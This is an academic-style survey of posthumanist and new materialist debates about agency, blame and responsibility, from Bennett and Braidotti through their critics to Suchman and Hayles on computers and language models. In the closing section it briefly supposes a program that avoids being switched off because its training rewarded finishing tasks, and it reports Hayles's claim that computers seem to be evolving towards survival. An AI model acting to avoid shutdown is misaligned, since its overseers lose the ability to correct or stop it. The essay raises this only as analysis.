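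A reader correctly replied under the post that Bennett discusses deregulation at some length. Bennett describes how it discouraged plants from producing reactive power, and she accuses energy companies of exploiting the grid for profit without maintaining it. Cubitt then changed his objection, suggesting that she still treats the economic and technical systems as separate, and that the grid consists of the incompatible demands people make on it, including the demand that it keep working regardless.

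The revised objection is better, though it doesn't show that profit was the main cause. Cubitt admits that it is hard to show that FirstEnergy moved power in and out of the region as Enron had done in California. A publicly owned utility can also neglect its trees. Bennett says she would enjoy calling deregulation and corporate greed the real culprits, but can honestly say only that corporations are one place where reform might help. Her answer is cautious, but it doesn't tell a legislator with a limited budget whether to begin with the market, the trees or the software.

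Bennett also urges caution about blame on moral grounds, because she thinks politicians who look for a guilty party to punish often end up justifying revenge. She wouldn't give up outrage altogether, though. In the interview with Khan, she says humans have a responsibility to notice the effects of the assemblages they belong to and to change those assemblages so that they cause less suffering. For a FirstEnergy technician at 14:54, this would have meant doing roughly what NERC later recommended and telling the operators that the computers had failed.

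Bennett ends her chapter by saying that people can either acknowledge that agency is distributed and resist the politics of blame, or continue to understate what things do in the hope of holding particular people to account. NERC's denial that the causes were inanimate is a fairly clear case of the second. But people don't have to choose between the two, because the task force described in detail what the software and the trees did and still held FirstEnergy responsible for both.

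## Braidotti's posthuman subject, and who was counted as human

Barad and Bennett both ask people to take responsibility for the groupings they belong to, but neither says much about the person who should do this. The feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti puts that person at the centre of her theory in *The Posthuman* (2013). She rejects the self-owning individual as firmly as they do, and agrees with new materialists that matter organises itself. But she thinks politics still needs a subject, and that the old one never represented humanity as a whole.

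Scholars in Black and Indigenous studies had their own reasons to doubt that it did. Several also doubt that people long denied full human status have much to gain from moving beyond the human.

### Why keep a subject?

Braidotti's main target is Latour and science studies. She had already sided with Haraway against him in *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2006), because Haraway kept the subject for the sake of ethical and political accountability. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti complains that science studies researchers describe closely how technologies work but stay neutral about the inequality that comes with them. She argues that questions about values, belonging and government assume somebody who holds the values and belongs, so "one needs at least some subject position". She doesn't aim this criticism at Barad or Bennett, and cites both with approval in *Posthuman Critical Theory* (2016).

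Braidotti is equally critical of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who responds to the upheavals of globalisation by reaffirming universal humanist values. She is glad that Nussbaum takes the idea of the subject seriously, but objects that Nussbaum ties it to individualism and fixed identities again.

For Braidotti, the subject is a body in a particular place, formed by its relations with other people, animals, machines and the earth. A farmer might keep a herd, have a pacemaker and work land that a river floods every spring. On the liberal picture, she is a complete person who also happens to have these relations. Braidotti would say that they helped to make her the person she is, and that her conscious idea of herself came later. Braidotti bases this on a view she takes from Spinoza, by way of Deleuze and Guattari, that mind, body, culture and technology are all continuous with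 one self-organising matter.

Braidotti grounds accountability in what feminists call the politics of location, which means saying where one stands and what power one has there. One of her examples is the death of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011. Before rebels shot him, French jets and an American drone had bombed his convoy, and the drone's operator was at a base outside Las Vegas. Braidotti asks whether such an operator is a pilot, and how he differs from the airmen who bombed Hiroshima. She leaves both questions open, but her theory suggests that the operator and his commanders each answer for what they could do from where they were, although none of them acted alone. This is more specific than Barad's account of responsibility, because what each person answers for depends on the power he had. It still doesn't specify how a court should divide the responsibility.

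Braidotti also calls the subject "non-unitary", which could mean two things. She may mean that people are divided and don't fully understand themselves. Frankfurt's unwilling addict fits that description, and he is still one agent. But in 2016 she described the subject as an assemblage of human, machinic and other elements. If the drone is literally part of the subject, it is much harder to say who is accountable.

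### Can a relational subject change its mind?

Critical realists, who hold that people and social structures each have real powers of their own, have challenged Braidotti's relational account of the subject. The British sociologist Margaret Archer argued that people exercise their powers through reflexivity, the inner conversation in which they weigh what they care about against their circumstances. One objection to Braidotti is that if relations make up the whole person, the person has nothing apart from those relations with which to judge them.

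That objection seems too strong. A child learns to speak from her parents and can then use the language to contradict them, so a capacity that comes from relations can still belong to the person who has it.

Carrigan and Porpora (2021), in *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti’s Posthumanism*, make a more limited criticism. They find her defence of the subject the most compelling part of her work, and they point out that Archer's account is itself relational. When Braidotti says that subjects can detach themselves from the forms of power that shaped them, they think she is describing what Archer calls reflexivity. They object that she celebrates this capacity without explaining when people manage to use it, which leaves only the purely formal claim that "if people can change, things can change".

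Suppose a manager asks two clerks in the same office to falsify a record, and only one refuses. Braidotti's theory allows that either could have refused, but it doesn't help explain why one did. Archer would look at what each clerk cared about and how each thought through the request, and Bratman would ask whether the one who refused had a settled policy against lying.

Carrigan and Porpora also object to a passage in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) where Braidotti calls apportioning blame ineffectual and unjust, which they say she asserts without establishing. The passage is also hard to reconcile with her insistence on accountability. If nobody may blame a clerk who falsified a record, Braidotti needs to say what holding him accountable would involve.

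### The man in the circle

Braidotti's emblem of humanism is Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, the drawing of a naked man with outstretched limbs inside a circle and a square. She asks what this ideal of a male, white, European, handsome and able-bodied human has in common with most members of the species. In 2016 she added that "Man" lives in a city, speaks a standard language, is heterosexual and is a full citizen of a recognised state. The description of the subject as a property owner comes from the literary theorist Cary Wolfe, whose phrase "citizen, rights-holder, property-owner" Braidotti quotes on the first page of her book.

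Braidotti argues that humanists left some people out, and also that treating one way of being human as the standard for everybody makes any difference from it look like a defect. As she puts it, "to be 'different from' came to mean to be 'less than'". Europeans could then treat women, colonised peoples and animals as disposable, and had little reason to learn much about them. She therefore regards "human" as a norm that regulates access to privileges, even when people use it as if it only named a species.

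A drawing is weak evidence of what philosophers believed, and Kant's writing is better evidence. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he said that a voting citizen must not be a child or a woman and must be his own master, which required some property, though a trade or skill could count. Locke held shares in the slave-trading Royal African Company. He also helped prepare the 1669 constitution of Carolina, which gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves, although scholars disagree about how much of it he wrote.

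A humanist can reply that both men failed to live up to their own principles, since Locke's definition of a person fits an enslaved woman as well as it fits Locke. Braidotti concedes that emancipation is among humanism's most valuable legacies, and she names freedom as her favourite humanist ideal. But she finds it impossible to separate the good in humanism from the bad, because individualism breeds egotism and self-determination can turn into domination. That is a reason to watch self-determination closely, but a poor reason to give it up, particularly for people who have never had it.

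### Braidotti on AI

In 2013, responding to a report in *The Economist* on military and civilian robots, Braidotti wrote that autonomous machines would come to make life-or-death decisions "and thus assume agency". But she denied that machines would have any built-in morality, and called technology "normatively neutral". In this report's terms, she allowed such machines something like goal-directed agency and left open whether they would ever decide morally.

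In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) describes AI as "computational statistics to the nth power" and says its algorithms favour results that fit dominant norms and treat differences as errors or noise. Her examples include automated border control, military drones and face recognition. She also objects to what she calls corporate "pan-humanity", the habit of talking about AI as something that will threaten or enhance humanity as a whole. She thinks this brings "Man" back because it hides the question of which people will be enhanced and which will be put under surveillance. Critics of "human-centric" AI law have a similar worry.

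Braidotti still describes herself as a lover of technology, with roots in the cyberfeminism of the 1990s. She wants regulation along the lines the European Commission proposed, and open, decentralised systems that communities run. Her essay is short and doesn't examine any particular system, so its claims about bias depend on other people's research.

She ends by proposing that people reimagine AI as "an agent of radical relationality", which marginalised groups could reclaim as "a tool for their own empowerment". Calling AI both an agent and a tool in one sentence suggests that she doesn't mean "agent" very strictly. Her real concern is who owns AI systems and what the owners use them for, and someone who thinks the systems have no agency could share it. More broadly, she wants to give nonhumans legal standing, but Carrigan and Porpora warn that a firm might use its robots' legal status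 to protect itself from challenges over mass redundancies.

### Beyond whose human?

Foucault dated the concept of "man" to about 1800 and attributed it to changes within European scholarship. In her 2003 essay *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter traced it to the Renaissance and the conquest of the Americas. In her account, medieval Christians measured people by their closeness to God. As European thinkers became more secular, they measured people by reason instead, and classed Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as their irrational opposite. In the nineteenth century, they drew a new measure from biology and economics. Man was now someone favoured by evolution and successful in the market, while Black people and the poor appeared to be those whom evolution had selected against.

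Wynter's criticism is that Western middle-class Man, who is only one version of the human, passes for the human itself. She calls this "overrepresentation". She doesn't conclude that we should abandon the idea of the human. In her view, human beings are both biological and storytelling creatures, and the stories a society tells about who is fully human shape what its members feel and do, so other stories are possible. Her account describes something all human beings share, which puts her closer to humanism than her attack on Man might suggest.

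In a 2002 essay on Black popular music, Alexander Weheliye made a similar argument against Hayles. Her history begins with Macpherson's self-owner and traces that idea into computing. But the law treated enslaved people as somebody else's property, so her starting point excludes them. Weheliye pointed instead to R&B singers who ran their voices through machines such as the vocoder, mixing the human and the mechanical without any fantasy of leaving the body behind.

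In *Habeas Viscus* (2014), Alexander Weheliye describes race as a set of political processes that sort people into full humans, not-quite-humans and nonhumans. He is wary of asking the law to move people up this scale because, he argues, those who gain legal recognition have to accept a definition of the person based on property.

In 2015, Zakiyyah Iman Jackson asked posthumanists whose conception of humanity they were proposing to move beyond. In *Becoming Human* (2020), she argues that slavery made use of Black people's humanity while treating them as raw material that owners could shape into almost anything. She rejects the common view that racists simply denied that Black people were human. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved* (1987), one of the novels she discusses, a slaveholder has his pupils list an enslaved woman's human characteristics on one side of the page and her animal ones on the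 other.

Similarly, Virginia law held an enslaved man answerable for his acts while denying that he owned himself. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said that Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them, but only two if a white man did. He took this as an admission that the slave was "a moral, intellectual, and responsible being".

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that recognizing people as human is enough to protect them. It is also a problem for posthumanists who expect that blurring the line between humans and animals will end the ranking of people, since slaveholders blurred that line too. Braidotti at least sees the difficulty. She acknowledges that feminists and race theorists distrust attempts to take apart a position they never had the right to occupy, and she warns that being posthuman doesn't put anyone beyond the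 reach of power.

### Older teachings about nonhumans

Zoe Todd, a Métis anthropologist from Canada, heard Latour lecture in Edinburgh in 2013. He spoke about the climate as a matter of common concern, and she waited for him to credit the Indigenous thinkers who had long taught something similar, but he didn't mention them. She was thinking of the Inuit concept of *sila*, which covers both weather and the breath or force that animates living things. In *An Indigenous Feminist's Take on the Ontological Turn* (2016), Todd charges that European and American theorists win praise for discovering that nonhumans act, while Indigenous people who have lived by that idea for generations go uncited and often unhired.

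Todd's complaint is mainly about who gets to count as a theorist. Bennett can show how she got her ideas from Spinoza, and similar ideas needn't have a common source, but that doesn't answer the complaint. It also matters that theorists leave out duties. In Paulatuuq, the Arctic community where Todd has done research, relations between people and fish involve duties and rules of conduct. In Bennett's account, a landfill affects people, but they have no duties to it.

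*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, applies Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to AI, presenting them as distinct approaches and not as one Indigenous position. It begins by asking what relationship people should have with AI, whereas most philosophers would begin by asking what AI is. Arista starts from the Hawaiian word for land, *ʻāina*, "that which feeds", and from the duty to care for what feeds you. Pechawis considers whether the Cree circle of kinship could include AI. Kite starts from Lakota teachings in which stones can speak and help. Computers are made from minerals, so on her account people's obligations begin with how they obtain the materials.

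The essay's shared conclusion is that people should treat AI systems with respect and reciprocity, never as mere tools or slaves. This doesn't require AI systems to be answerable agents, since people also have duties to newborn babies and dead grandparents, who can't explain themselves. Kinship as the essay describes it runs both ways, so a program that its owner designed to extract money or data from people would be a bad relative. This is a reply to sceptics who might point out that a company would welcome its customers regarding its chatbot as a relative.

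### Widening humanism or replacing it

These critics agree that "Man" did not represent all humans, but they disagree about whether to keep humanism. The Martinican poet Aimé Césaire called in 1955 for a humanism "made to the measure of the world". His former pupil Frantz Fanon wanted to rescue humanism from the Europeans who had betrayed it, and the British sociologist Paul Gilroy defends the ideals of the Enlightenment on similar grounds. Braidotti reports this about Fanon and Gilroy, but she also lists all three as sources for her own critical posthumanism, which makes their humanism look closer to her position than it is.

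Wynter would keep the human and discard Man. Weheliye and Jackson distrust admission to humanity on the existing terms, and Jackson also distrusts the promise of a "beyond". Todd and *Making Kin with the Machines* draw on traditions that never put Man at the centre, so the choice between keeping the human and moving beyond it is partly other people's.

The difference would matter at a border where a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned travellers. Someone who wants to widen humanism will demand a system that recognises every face equally well. Weheliye's argument implies that this could make things worse, because an accurate scanner would more efficiently sort people into those who may enter and those who may not. A traveller whom the system has wrongly stopped still has good reason to want the error fixed, and to want an official who has to explain it to her.

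## Objections to the agency of things, and the replies

Most critics of new materialism accept that things affect what happens, but they deny that this amounts to agency or think that calling it agency does political harm. Several of their objections rest on differences between people and things. For example, a traveller wrongly stopped by a face-recognition system can ask an official to explain his actions, but she can't ask the scanner.

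### The triviality dilemma

The claim that things act seems to be either trivial or unsupported. If it means only that things make a difference, it is true of every pebble, and hardly anyone has ever denied it. A stronger claim, such as that things pursue goals or act for reasons, would be surprising, but its defenders would have to show that storms and metals do this, and nobody has.

The psychologist Torill Christine Lindstrøm uses the first half of this dilemma against archaeologists in *Agency 'in itself'* (2015). She argues that "agency" means nothing if it applies to everything that has effects, and she wants separate words for agents and for things that merely have effects. She criticizes the archaeologist Christopher Witmore, who says that a Roman road still directs pedestrians along Oxford Street in London. Lindstrøm doesn't dispute the fact but doubts that such findings are new,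 since biologists and psychologists have long studied how people and their surroundings change each other. Cooked food, for example, altered human teeth and jaws, which in turn affected the brain.

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg (2017) makes the same distinction in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*. He wants to keep the line between subjects and objects but draw it more carefully, by asking what is sentient and what depends on symbols. On his view, an avalanche that buries a village has consequences but does not act, because it doesn't feel or intend anything.

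One reply is that people can know something and still neglect it. In the 1880s, yellow fever and malaria killed thousands of the workers digging a French canal across Panama, and a history of the project's failure that discussed only engineers and investors would be a bad one. Bennett likewise told Khan that she was trying to take things more seriously than other political theorists had. This reply justifies looking for the effects of mosquitoes or metals, but it gives no reason to call them agents.

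In *Rethinking Agency*, Coole (2005) questions the dilemma's assumption that a thing either has agency or lacks it, and breaks agency into capacities that can occur separately. Politics needs something with enough force to have effects and enough reflexivity to care what they are, and therefore with some motivation and freedom. Coole looks for these capacities without assuming who or what has them.

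She arranges them on a spectrum. One end consists of bodily responses that come before thought. For example, a man who sincerely believes in equality may stiffen when a stranger of another race sits beside him, and the stranger may understand the gesture. The middle consists of individuals and groups that hold together for a while. In the late 1960s, for example, women compared complaints that each had thought private, found that they shared them, and formed a movement. The far end consists of social fields that many people's actions have produced and nobody designed.

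This is a good account of bodies and movements, but it doesn't help with metals. Everything on the 2005 spectrum is a human body, a person, a group or a pattern in human relations. Coole says that even the social field has no motivation or purpose as such, and that it would be a category error to call its structures free. A storm has the force she requires but shows no concern about its effects.

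Coole later became less strict. The online almanac New Materialism quotes a 2010 essay in which she imagines matter as "already saturated with agentic capacities". In *Agentic Capacities and Capacious Historical Materialism* (2013), she treats the ability to alter the course of events as enough for agency. Storms and metals meet that standard, but only because it equates agency with efficacy.

Besides denying that any single thing has real agency on its own, Bennett conceded to Khan that she may "even over-emphasize" what nonhuman forces contribute, to counter "the narcissistic reflex of human language and thought". Her strong language is therefore partly a corrective, and she should justify it by showing that it works.

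Bennett claims only an indirect link between seeing matter as lively and behaving better, and one of her own examples suggests that the link can fail. She described a television advertisement in which young people in Gap khakis danced to swing music. The trousers seemed alive to her, and she hoped that people could put the energy she felt to ethical use. But the advertisers had made the trousers seem alive to sell them. Bennett admitted that a feeling so easy to redirect can't be relied on to keep serving a good cause either, and that she had made putting it to ethical use sound easier than it is.

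### Owners, classes and states

Hornborg is mainly worried about power. Marx used "fetishism" for the mistake of treating a relation between people as a property of a thing. A banknote can buy bread only because people accept it, though the power to do so seems to belong to the note. Hornborg (2015) extends the idea to machines in *The Political Economy of Technofetishism*. A tractor, unlike a banknote, seems to work whatever anyone believes about it, but a farmer can run one only while he can afford steel and diesel, which depends on prices and exchange rates that people set. Someone who credits the tractor with agency may overlook the people whose cheap labour keeps it running. Posthumanists tend to find the word "fetishism" condescending, since it implies that people who see powers in things are confused.

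Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, makes a related argument about climate change in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018). He thinks people can conceive of resisting the fossil economy only if they attribute to human beings an agency that nothing else has. A review of the book in Monthly Review bluntly concludes that "new materialism means we can do nothing".

That doesn't follow, because a sailor who knows what the wind can do is no less able to steer. Malm also needs matter to have effects, since he argues that nature is making itself felt again in a warming world. *New materialism and the politics of climate action* (Muldoon, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2025) similarly begins from a crisis that human activity and natural feedback loops drive together. Malm and his opponents agree that carbon dioxide has effects, but disagree about how to describe the people who release it.

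Malm's earlier book *Fossil Capital* (2016) makes the objection more persuasive. British cotton manufacturers in the early nineteenth century had plenty of cheap water power. Malm argues that they turned to steam largely because they could put steam engines in towns, where workers were plentiful and easier to discipline. Someone who listed coal, iron, cotton and steam as the mill's actants could easily miss this motive. But coal is still part of the explanation, because manufacturers could bring it to Manchester, which they couldn't do with a river. Viewpoint Magazine criticizes Malm for turning unresolved problems into choices between two sides, such as historical materialism and new materialism. The history of the mills suggests that this choice is unnecessary.

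Bonnie Washick and Elizabeth Wingrove raised a harder problem in a 2015 exchange in *Contemporary Political Theory*. They pointed out that Marxist criticism relies on the distinction between humans and things. The complaint that a factory treats its workers as things makes sense only if workers are not things. They also argued that theorists who stress that assemblages are temporary and unpredictable have difficulty explaining lasting inequalities.

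A new materialist might describe how cold walls, cooking steam, old plaster and mould in a damp flat combine to make a child ill. That description would be accurate and might help a builder. But the mould isn't what keeps poor families there, even though it grows back after each cleaning. If the flat has gone to one poor family after another for forty years, the explanation also has to include who owns it, what the family can afford elsewhere, and whether the law lets the landlord evict a tenant who complains.

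Bennett replied in the same exchange with "Ontology, sensibility, and action". In her account, a theory of matter can affect politics through sensibility. She had explained to Khan that the theory changes what people notice and feel, and so may change what they do. When Khan put a left-wing sceptic's objections to her, she said that consumers' attraction to commodities had to go together with a commitment to reorganise work. But she warned that anyone who thinks capitalism recaptures every force it releases has turned it into "a (perhaps evil) god and us into its servants or victims".

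Bennett's reply is a fair warning to Marxists who leave no room for surprise. She explains how resistance might begin, since a tenant who starts to notice the mould may well organise her neighbours, but not why the flat has stayed damp for forty years. She can answer the complaint about treating workers as things, because she wants people to reduce the suffering that assemblages cause. If suffering is what matters, a factory can wrong its workers but not its looms. But that answer depends on the distinction between sentient and non-sentient things, which is one of those Hornborg wanted to keep.

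Some critics attack a cruder theory than the one Bennett holds. *Why the Turn to Matter Matters* (2024) argues that post-Marxists have mischaracterised new materialism, which re-examines responsibility and human politics without rejecting them. For example, the editor's introduction to Cu Unjieng's *New materialism* (2018), a socialist activist's comment on Malm, describes a philosophy on which "inanimate matter has as much agency as humans", which Bennett has never claimed. But sympathetic writers encourage the misunderstanding. Serpil Oppermann, in a 2018 review of Malm's book, credits the movement with the claim that "matter in every form is agentic".

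The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis took a middle position on Latour in 2015. He concluded that anthropologists can accept Latour's idea of agency and still criticise capitalism, and that the problem is how they apply his theory. Latour insists on painstaking fieldwork, and a researcher who spends two years following pumps and paperwork around one village may never reach the bank in the capital. If Kipnis is right, researchers can fix this by following the connections further, without first deciding whether pumps have agency.

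### Attunement

Bennett's emphasis on sensibility leads to a different objection. Rekret (2016), in *A critique of new materialism*, argues that Bennett, Braidotti and Barad all ask readers to become "attuned" or attentive to matter, and treat people who resist as resentful, reactive or arrogant. If a critic asks how anyone could know what matter is like apart from human ways of thinking, the question seems to show a bad attitude, so nobody has to answer it. Rekret calls this a sort of "epistemic blackmail".

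In his view, it lets theorists leave out the social conditions under which people came to think of matter as passive. He traces these conditions to the beginnings of capitalism in Europe, when landowners enclosed common land and people who had lived off it had to work for wages. Nature then came to look like a separate object for its owners to use. If he is right, a change of attitude won't reunite people with nature while these property arrangements remain.

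Rekret argues that the old boundaries remain even where technology seems to have dissolved them. Doctors at the University of California removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, and researchers turned its cells into a valuable cell line, which they patented. In 1990 the California Supreme Court held that the line was their invention and that Moore had no property in it. Rekret recognises Locke's reasoning in this ruling, because the cells counted as raw material until the scientists mixed their labour with them. A posthumanist might see a person whose body now extends into a laboratory, but the law still treated the cell line as patented property with owners.

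The court also let Moore sue his doctor for not telling him about the research and the money at stake, even though the researchers owned the cell line. This complicates Rekret's picture a little, because a legal system that favours owners may also hold them to account.

Rekret makes a more specific criticism of Bennett on stem cells. In discussing George W. Bush's restrictions on federal funding for research on human embryos, Bennett contrasts his supporters' belief in a soul with her own view that all matter is vital. Rekret objects that she leaves out where the research industry gets its material. Much of it comes from women at fertility clinics, whom the industry persuades to donate by appealing to maternal care. Bennett is right that two theories of life were in conflict, but her account omits these donors and the people who profited.

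The blackmail charge fits Bennett and Braidotti better than Barad, who also offers an argument from physics that readers can check. Rekret's stronger objection to Barad, made against the discussion of ultrasound, is that Barad gives no evidence that people can change a boundary more easily once they see it could have been drawn elsewhere. Many people know that national borders are accidents of history, for example, but the borders stay where they are.

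Bennett has a partial answer. She told Khan that of course she supports due process and the rule of law, but that such norms don't take effect on their own. Americans, for example, would not repudiate torture while they were fearful and vengeful. That is probably true, and it shows why a political theorist should care about feelings, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that metal is vital. Rekret's history doesn't settle that question either, since the belief that matter is passive could be correct even if it arose because it suited landowners.

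The German sociologist Thomas Lemke shares Rekret's suspicion that ethics has replaced politics. In a 2018 article on Bennett, and again in *The Government of Things* (2021), he objects that she treats force as an inherent property of things. He argues that she therefore pays too little attention to how particular forces and inequalities arise, and ends up recommending a better personal sensibility.

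Lemke's alternative comes from lectures Foucault gave in 1978. Foucault discussed Guillaume de La Perrière, a sixteenth-century writer who defined government as the right arrangement of things. He used the example of a ship, whose captain governs the sailors by also looking after the vessel and cargo and allowing for winds, reefs and storms. Lemke proposes to study how such arrangements give people and things their different roles, instead of asking what powers matter has in itself. The researcher then also investigates the line between people and things.

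The case of the British slave ship *Zong* shows why Lemke's approach is useful. In 1781 the ship's crew threw about 130 captive Africans overboard, and the owners claimed on their insurance for lost cargo. An English jury at first found in the owners' favour. Anyone who began by listing the ship's human and nonhuman members would take for granted a division that the owners and insurers treated as a matter of commercial law. Lemke's approach directs attention to the insurers, merchants and judges who made that division. It is less useful when nobody arranged the outcome, as with the software error behind the 2003 blackout, and it doesn't determine which of the people involved should be held responsible.

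### The reader as a moral agent

New materialists usually want their readers to change. Kate Soper, a British philosopher, pointed out in "The Humanism in Posthumanism" (2012) that this request relies on the human moral powers that posthumanists play down. A writer who urges people to stop treating animals or matter as mere resources assumes that they can examine what they do, see a reason against it and stop. The paradox that Meißner finds in Barad's ethics is a specific case of this problem.

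Posthumanists could say, correctly, that they address human beings because only human beings read their books, but this doesn't explain why they expect the books to have an effect. A better reply, in line with what Bennett says about her own writing, is that human moral powers are real and also depend on things that aren't human, such as food. A judge may well deliberate badly when he is hungry, but he still has to give reasons for the sentence.

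Anyone who gives this reply accepts that people can answer for what they do in a way that food can't, which is what Soper needs. Bennett can accept the reply with little change to her position, because she already says that people have a responsibility to notice and alter harmful assemblages. It is more awkward for anyone who denies any important difference between humans and other things and then tells humans how to behave. The charge doesn't apply to Callon's scallop study, because he doesn't ask anyone to treat larvae better.

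### How far the objections reach

The triviality dilemma applies to every claim that all matter has agency, because nobody has described a kind of agency that is stronger than efficacy and that everything has. It also applies to Barad's account of agency as the redrawing of boundaries, since that account fits a freezing puddle and a parliament equally well.

The political objections apply to some writers more than others. An account that claims only that things have effects can include owners and laws among the causes, and it goes wrong only when the writer stops listing causes before reaching them. The danger is greater when a writer, like Bennett, argues that because an event has many causes, we should be less sure whom to blame. People with different obligations to each other can then look like similar parts of one assemblage.

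The critics are least convincing about goal-directed agency. A hurricane sustains itself by drawing heat from warm seas, but if it drifts over land, it dies out without correcting its course. A bacterium swimming towards sugar changes direction when the sugar gets scarcer. Hayles makes a roughly similar distinction between cognizers, which interpret information, and forces that don't. The claim that some nonhuman things have goal-directed agency can therefore be both true and informative, even though the same claim about all matter would be false.

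A thermostat is a problem for Hornborg's formula, because it is an artefact with goal-directed agency. He could reply that it feels nothing, so it has only consequences. But "consequences" would then cover both a branch falling across a road and a device correcting its own errors. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to stop the device, because it may compensate for what she does.

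## Posthumanist accounts of computers, from Suchman to language models

In the early 1980s, researchers at the photocopier company Xerox tried to build a machine that could help people who were using it wrongly. Customers had found one of the company's copiers too complicated, so the researchers added a computerised help system that asked people what they wanted to copy and then displayed instructions one step at a time. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people trying to use it and described what happened in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987).

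### What the photocopier could detect

Suchman had first-time users work in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was going on. She then set out each recording in columns. One column held everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect. Another held the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. The remaining columns gave the machine's displays and the designers' reasons for them.

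The designers had written a plan for each kind of job, and the system selected one based on the answers users gave at the start. It then matched each action it detected to a step in that plan. Some users wrongly thought they had made a mistake. Copying a bound book means repeating the same steps for every page, so the same instruction came up again, but people usually take a repeated instruction to mean they got it wrong the first time. Other users made a mistake without finding out, because their action happened to fit the plan and the next instruction appeared as usual. The machine couldn't detect what two users said to each other about their confusion, only that nobody had pressed anything.

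Suchman also disagreed with the many cognitive scientists at the time who thought people act by carrying out plans. She compared a plan to what a canoeist works out before going down rapids. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position, but once she is in the water she relies on skill and responds to the current. Bratman could accept this, since he expects plans to leave details open.

In the revised edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman agreed with Latour, Haraway and Barad that people and machines shape each other, and that the boundary between them depends partly on how people draw it. But she denied that the relation is symmetrical. The copier's users could doubt an instruction, ask each other what it meant and try another reading. The machine's designers had decided what it could detect and how it could respond. Suchman noticed similar preparation behind more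 lifelike machines. Videos of Kismet, a robot head at MIT, showed it responding expressively to its designer, but when Suchman and others visited, none of them could get it to behave coherently.

This asymmetry has since narrowed. Someone who tells a chatbot that it has misunderstood her will usually get a revised answer, which no Xerox user could get. But the chatbot still receives only the input its makers built it to accept, so it may miss something important that she says to a colleague.

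### Cognizers and material forces

While Suchman compared particular people with particular machines, Hayles has tried to say in general which things interpret what happens to them. In *Unthought* (2017) she defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". In her sense, interpreting means selecting among options, so an interpretation can be wrong. A rock rolling downhill doesn't interpret anything, because it doesn't select among options.

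The definition doesn't require consciousness. Hayles, in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, puts conscious thinking at the top of a pyramid. Below it is the implicit cognition that lets a practised cyclist ride while planning a meeting. At the bottom is nonconscious pattern recognition, which makes a walker step back from a snake before she knows she has seen one. In an experiment Hayles describes, people used a joystick to steer a cursor that researchers had set to veer 20, 40 or 60 degrees off course. Conscious learning took longer at larger angles, but implicit learning levelled off regardless of the angle, which suggests that two systems were at work.

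Hayles (2018), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, imagines someone taking notes in a conference room in Dubai. The note-taker thinks of herself as autonomous, but the city around her exists only because computers help to run its water, electricity and traffic. Hayles calls such a network a cognitive assemblage. Water and electricity belong to it, but she reserves the word "cognizers" for the people, organisms and machines that "direct, use, and interpret the material forces" on which it depends.

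Hayles disagrees with other new materialists on this point. In *Unthought* she welcomed their attention to the activity of matter, but complained that they said little about cognition and didn't distinguish beings that choose from forces that don't. Bennett, for example, lists coal, sweat and computer programs together as members of the power grid. Hayles would count the grid's operators, and probably some of their software, as cognizers, but not the coal. Unlike Barad, she also assumes that cognizers are fairly stable and exist before they join an assemblage.

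According to unSILOed Podcast's *Bacteria to AI*, a summary of an interview with her, she calls physical processes "agents" and reserves "actors" for cognitive systems, which select and adapt. This usage can mislead, because most philosophers would say that only something that can choose is an agent.

### Five marks of cognition

Hayles later made the definition more precise by listing five things an organism's behaviour must show: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She abbreviates them as SIRAL.

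Sensing means taking in information from the surroundings, as a bacterium does when it detects food. Interpreting begins very early. A classic study of frogs found that the eye sends the brain signals it has already organised, rather than a copy of the light falling on it. Responding flexibly means not always reacting in the same way. Karen Warkentin and her colleagues showed that the embryos of a Costa Rican tree frog can hatch early when a snake attacks the eggs, although biologists had usually regarded hatching as automatic. Anticipating means preparing for something that hasn't happened yet. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night towards the place where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for a few days without sunlight. Learning means that experience changes later behaviour. A young sunflower might be an example, since it adjusts to its new angle a few days after someone turns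 it round during the night.

Hayles denies cognition to devices that work solely by automatic feedback. In her view, a thermostat has goal-directed agency but no cognition, because it has no options and learns nothing. The charge of triviality therefore doesn't apply to her theory, which holds that bacteria interpret their surroundings but avalanches don't.

But the distinction is less clear than she needs it to be. She says that a response without choice is just a causal chain, but a frog's choices presumably have causes too. She also allows that a species can learn over evolutionary time, which could include many of the fixed adaptations she wants to exclude. When a tree drops its leaves as the weather cools, she takes this as a sign that anticipates winter, though it could equally be an automatic reaction.

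The possibility of error may be a better test. Hayles cites Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who argue that a bacterium makes only those distinctions it can act on, because each one uses energy, and that its environment eliminates the useless ones. A bacterium that swims towards poison fails by its own standard, which is staying alive. A program seems to have no such standard unless its designers' purposes count. Hayles told the unSILOed Podcast that computers began as designs but now seem to be evolving towards survival, the purpose all organisms have. If she is right, they may develop a standard of their own. But a program that avoids being switched off because its training rewarded finishing tasks might still be serving its designers' purpose badly, rather than pursuing a purpose of its own.

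### A conceptual world without a body

In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles sets out an "integrated cognitive framework", which puts people, all other living things and some computers on one spectrum. She uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an umwelt, the world as it appears to a creature given its senses and abilities. In a review also titled *Bacteria to AI*, Larsen (2026) quotes her asking "what the computer's umwelt is". Larsen also quotes her describing humans as guardians responsible for the welfare of all cognitive beings, "biological as well as technical". Her framework therefore gives humans a special duty even though it does not treat cognition as uniquely human.

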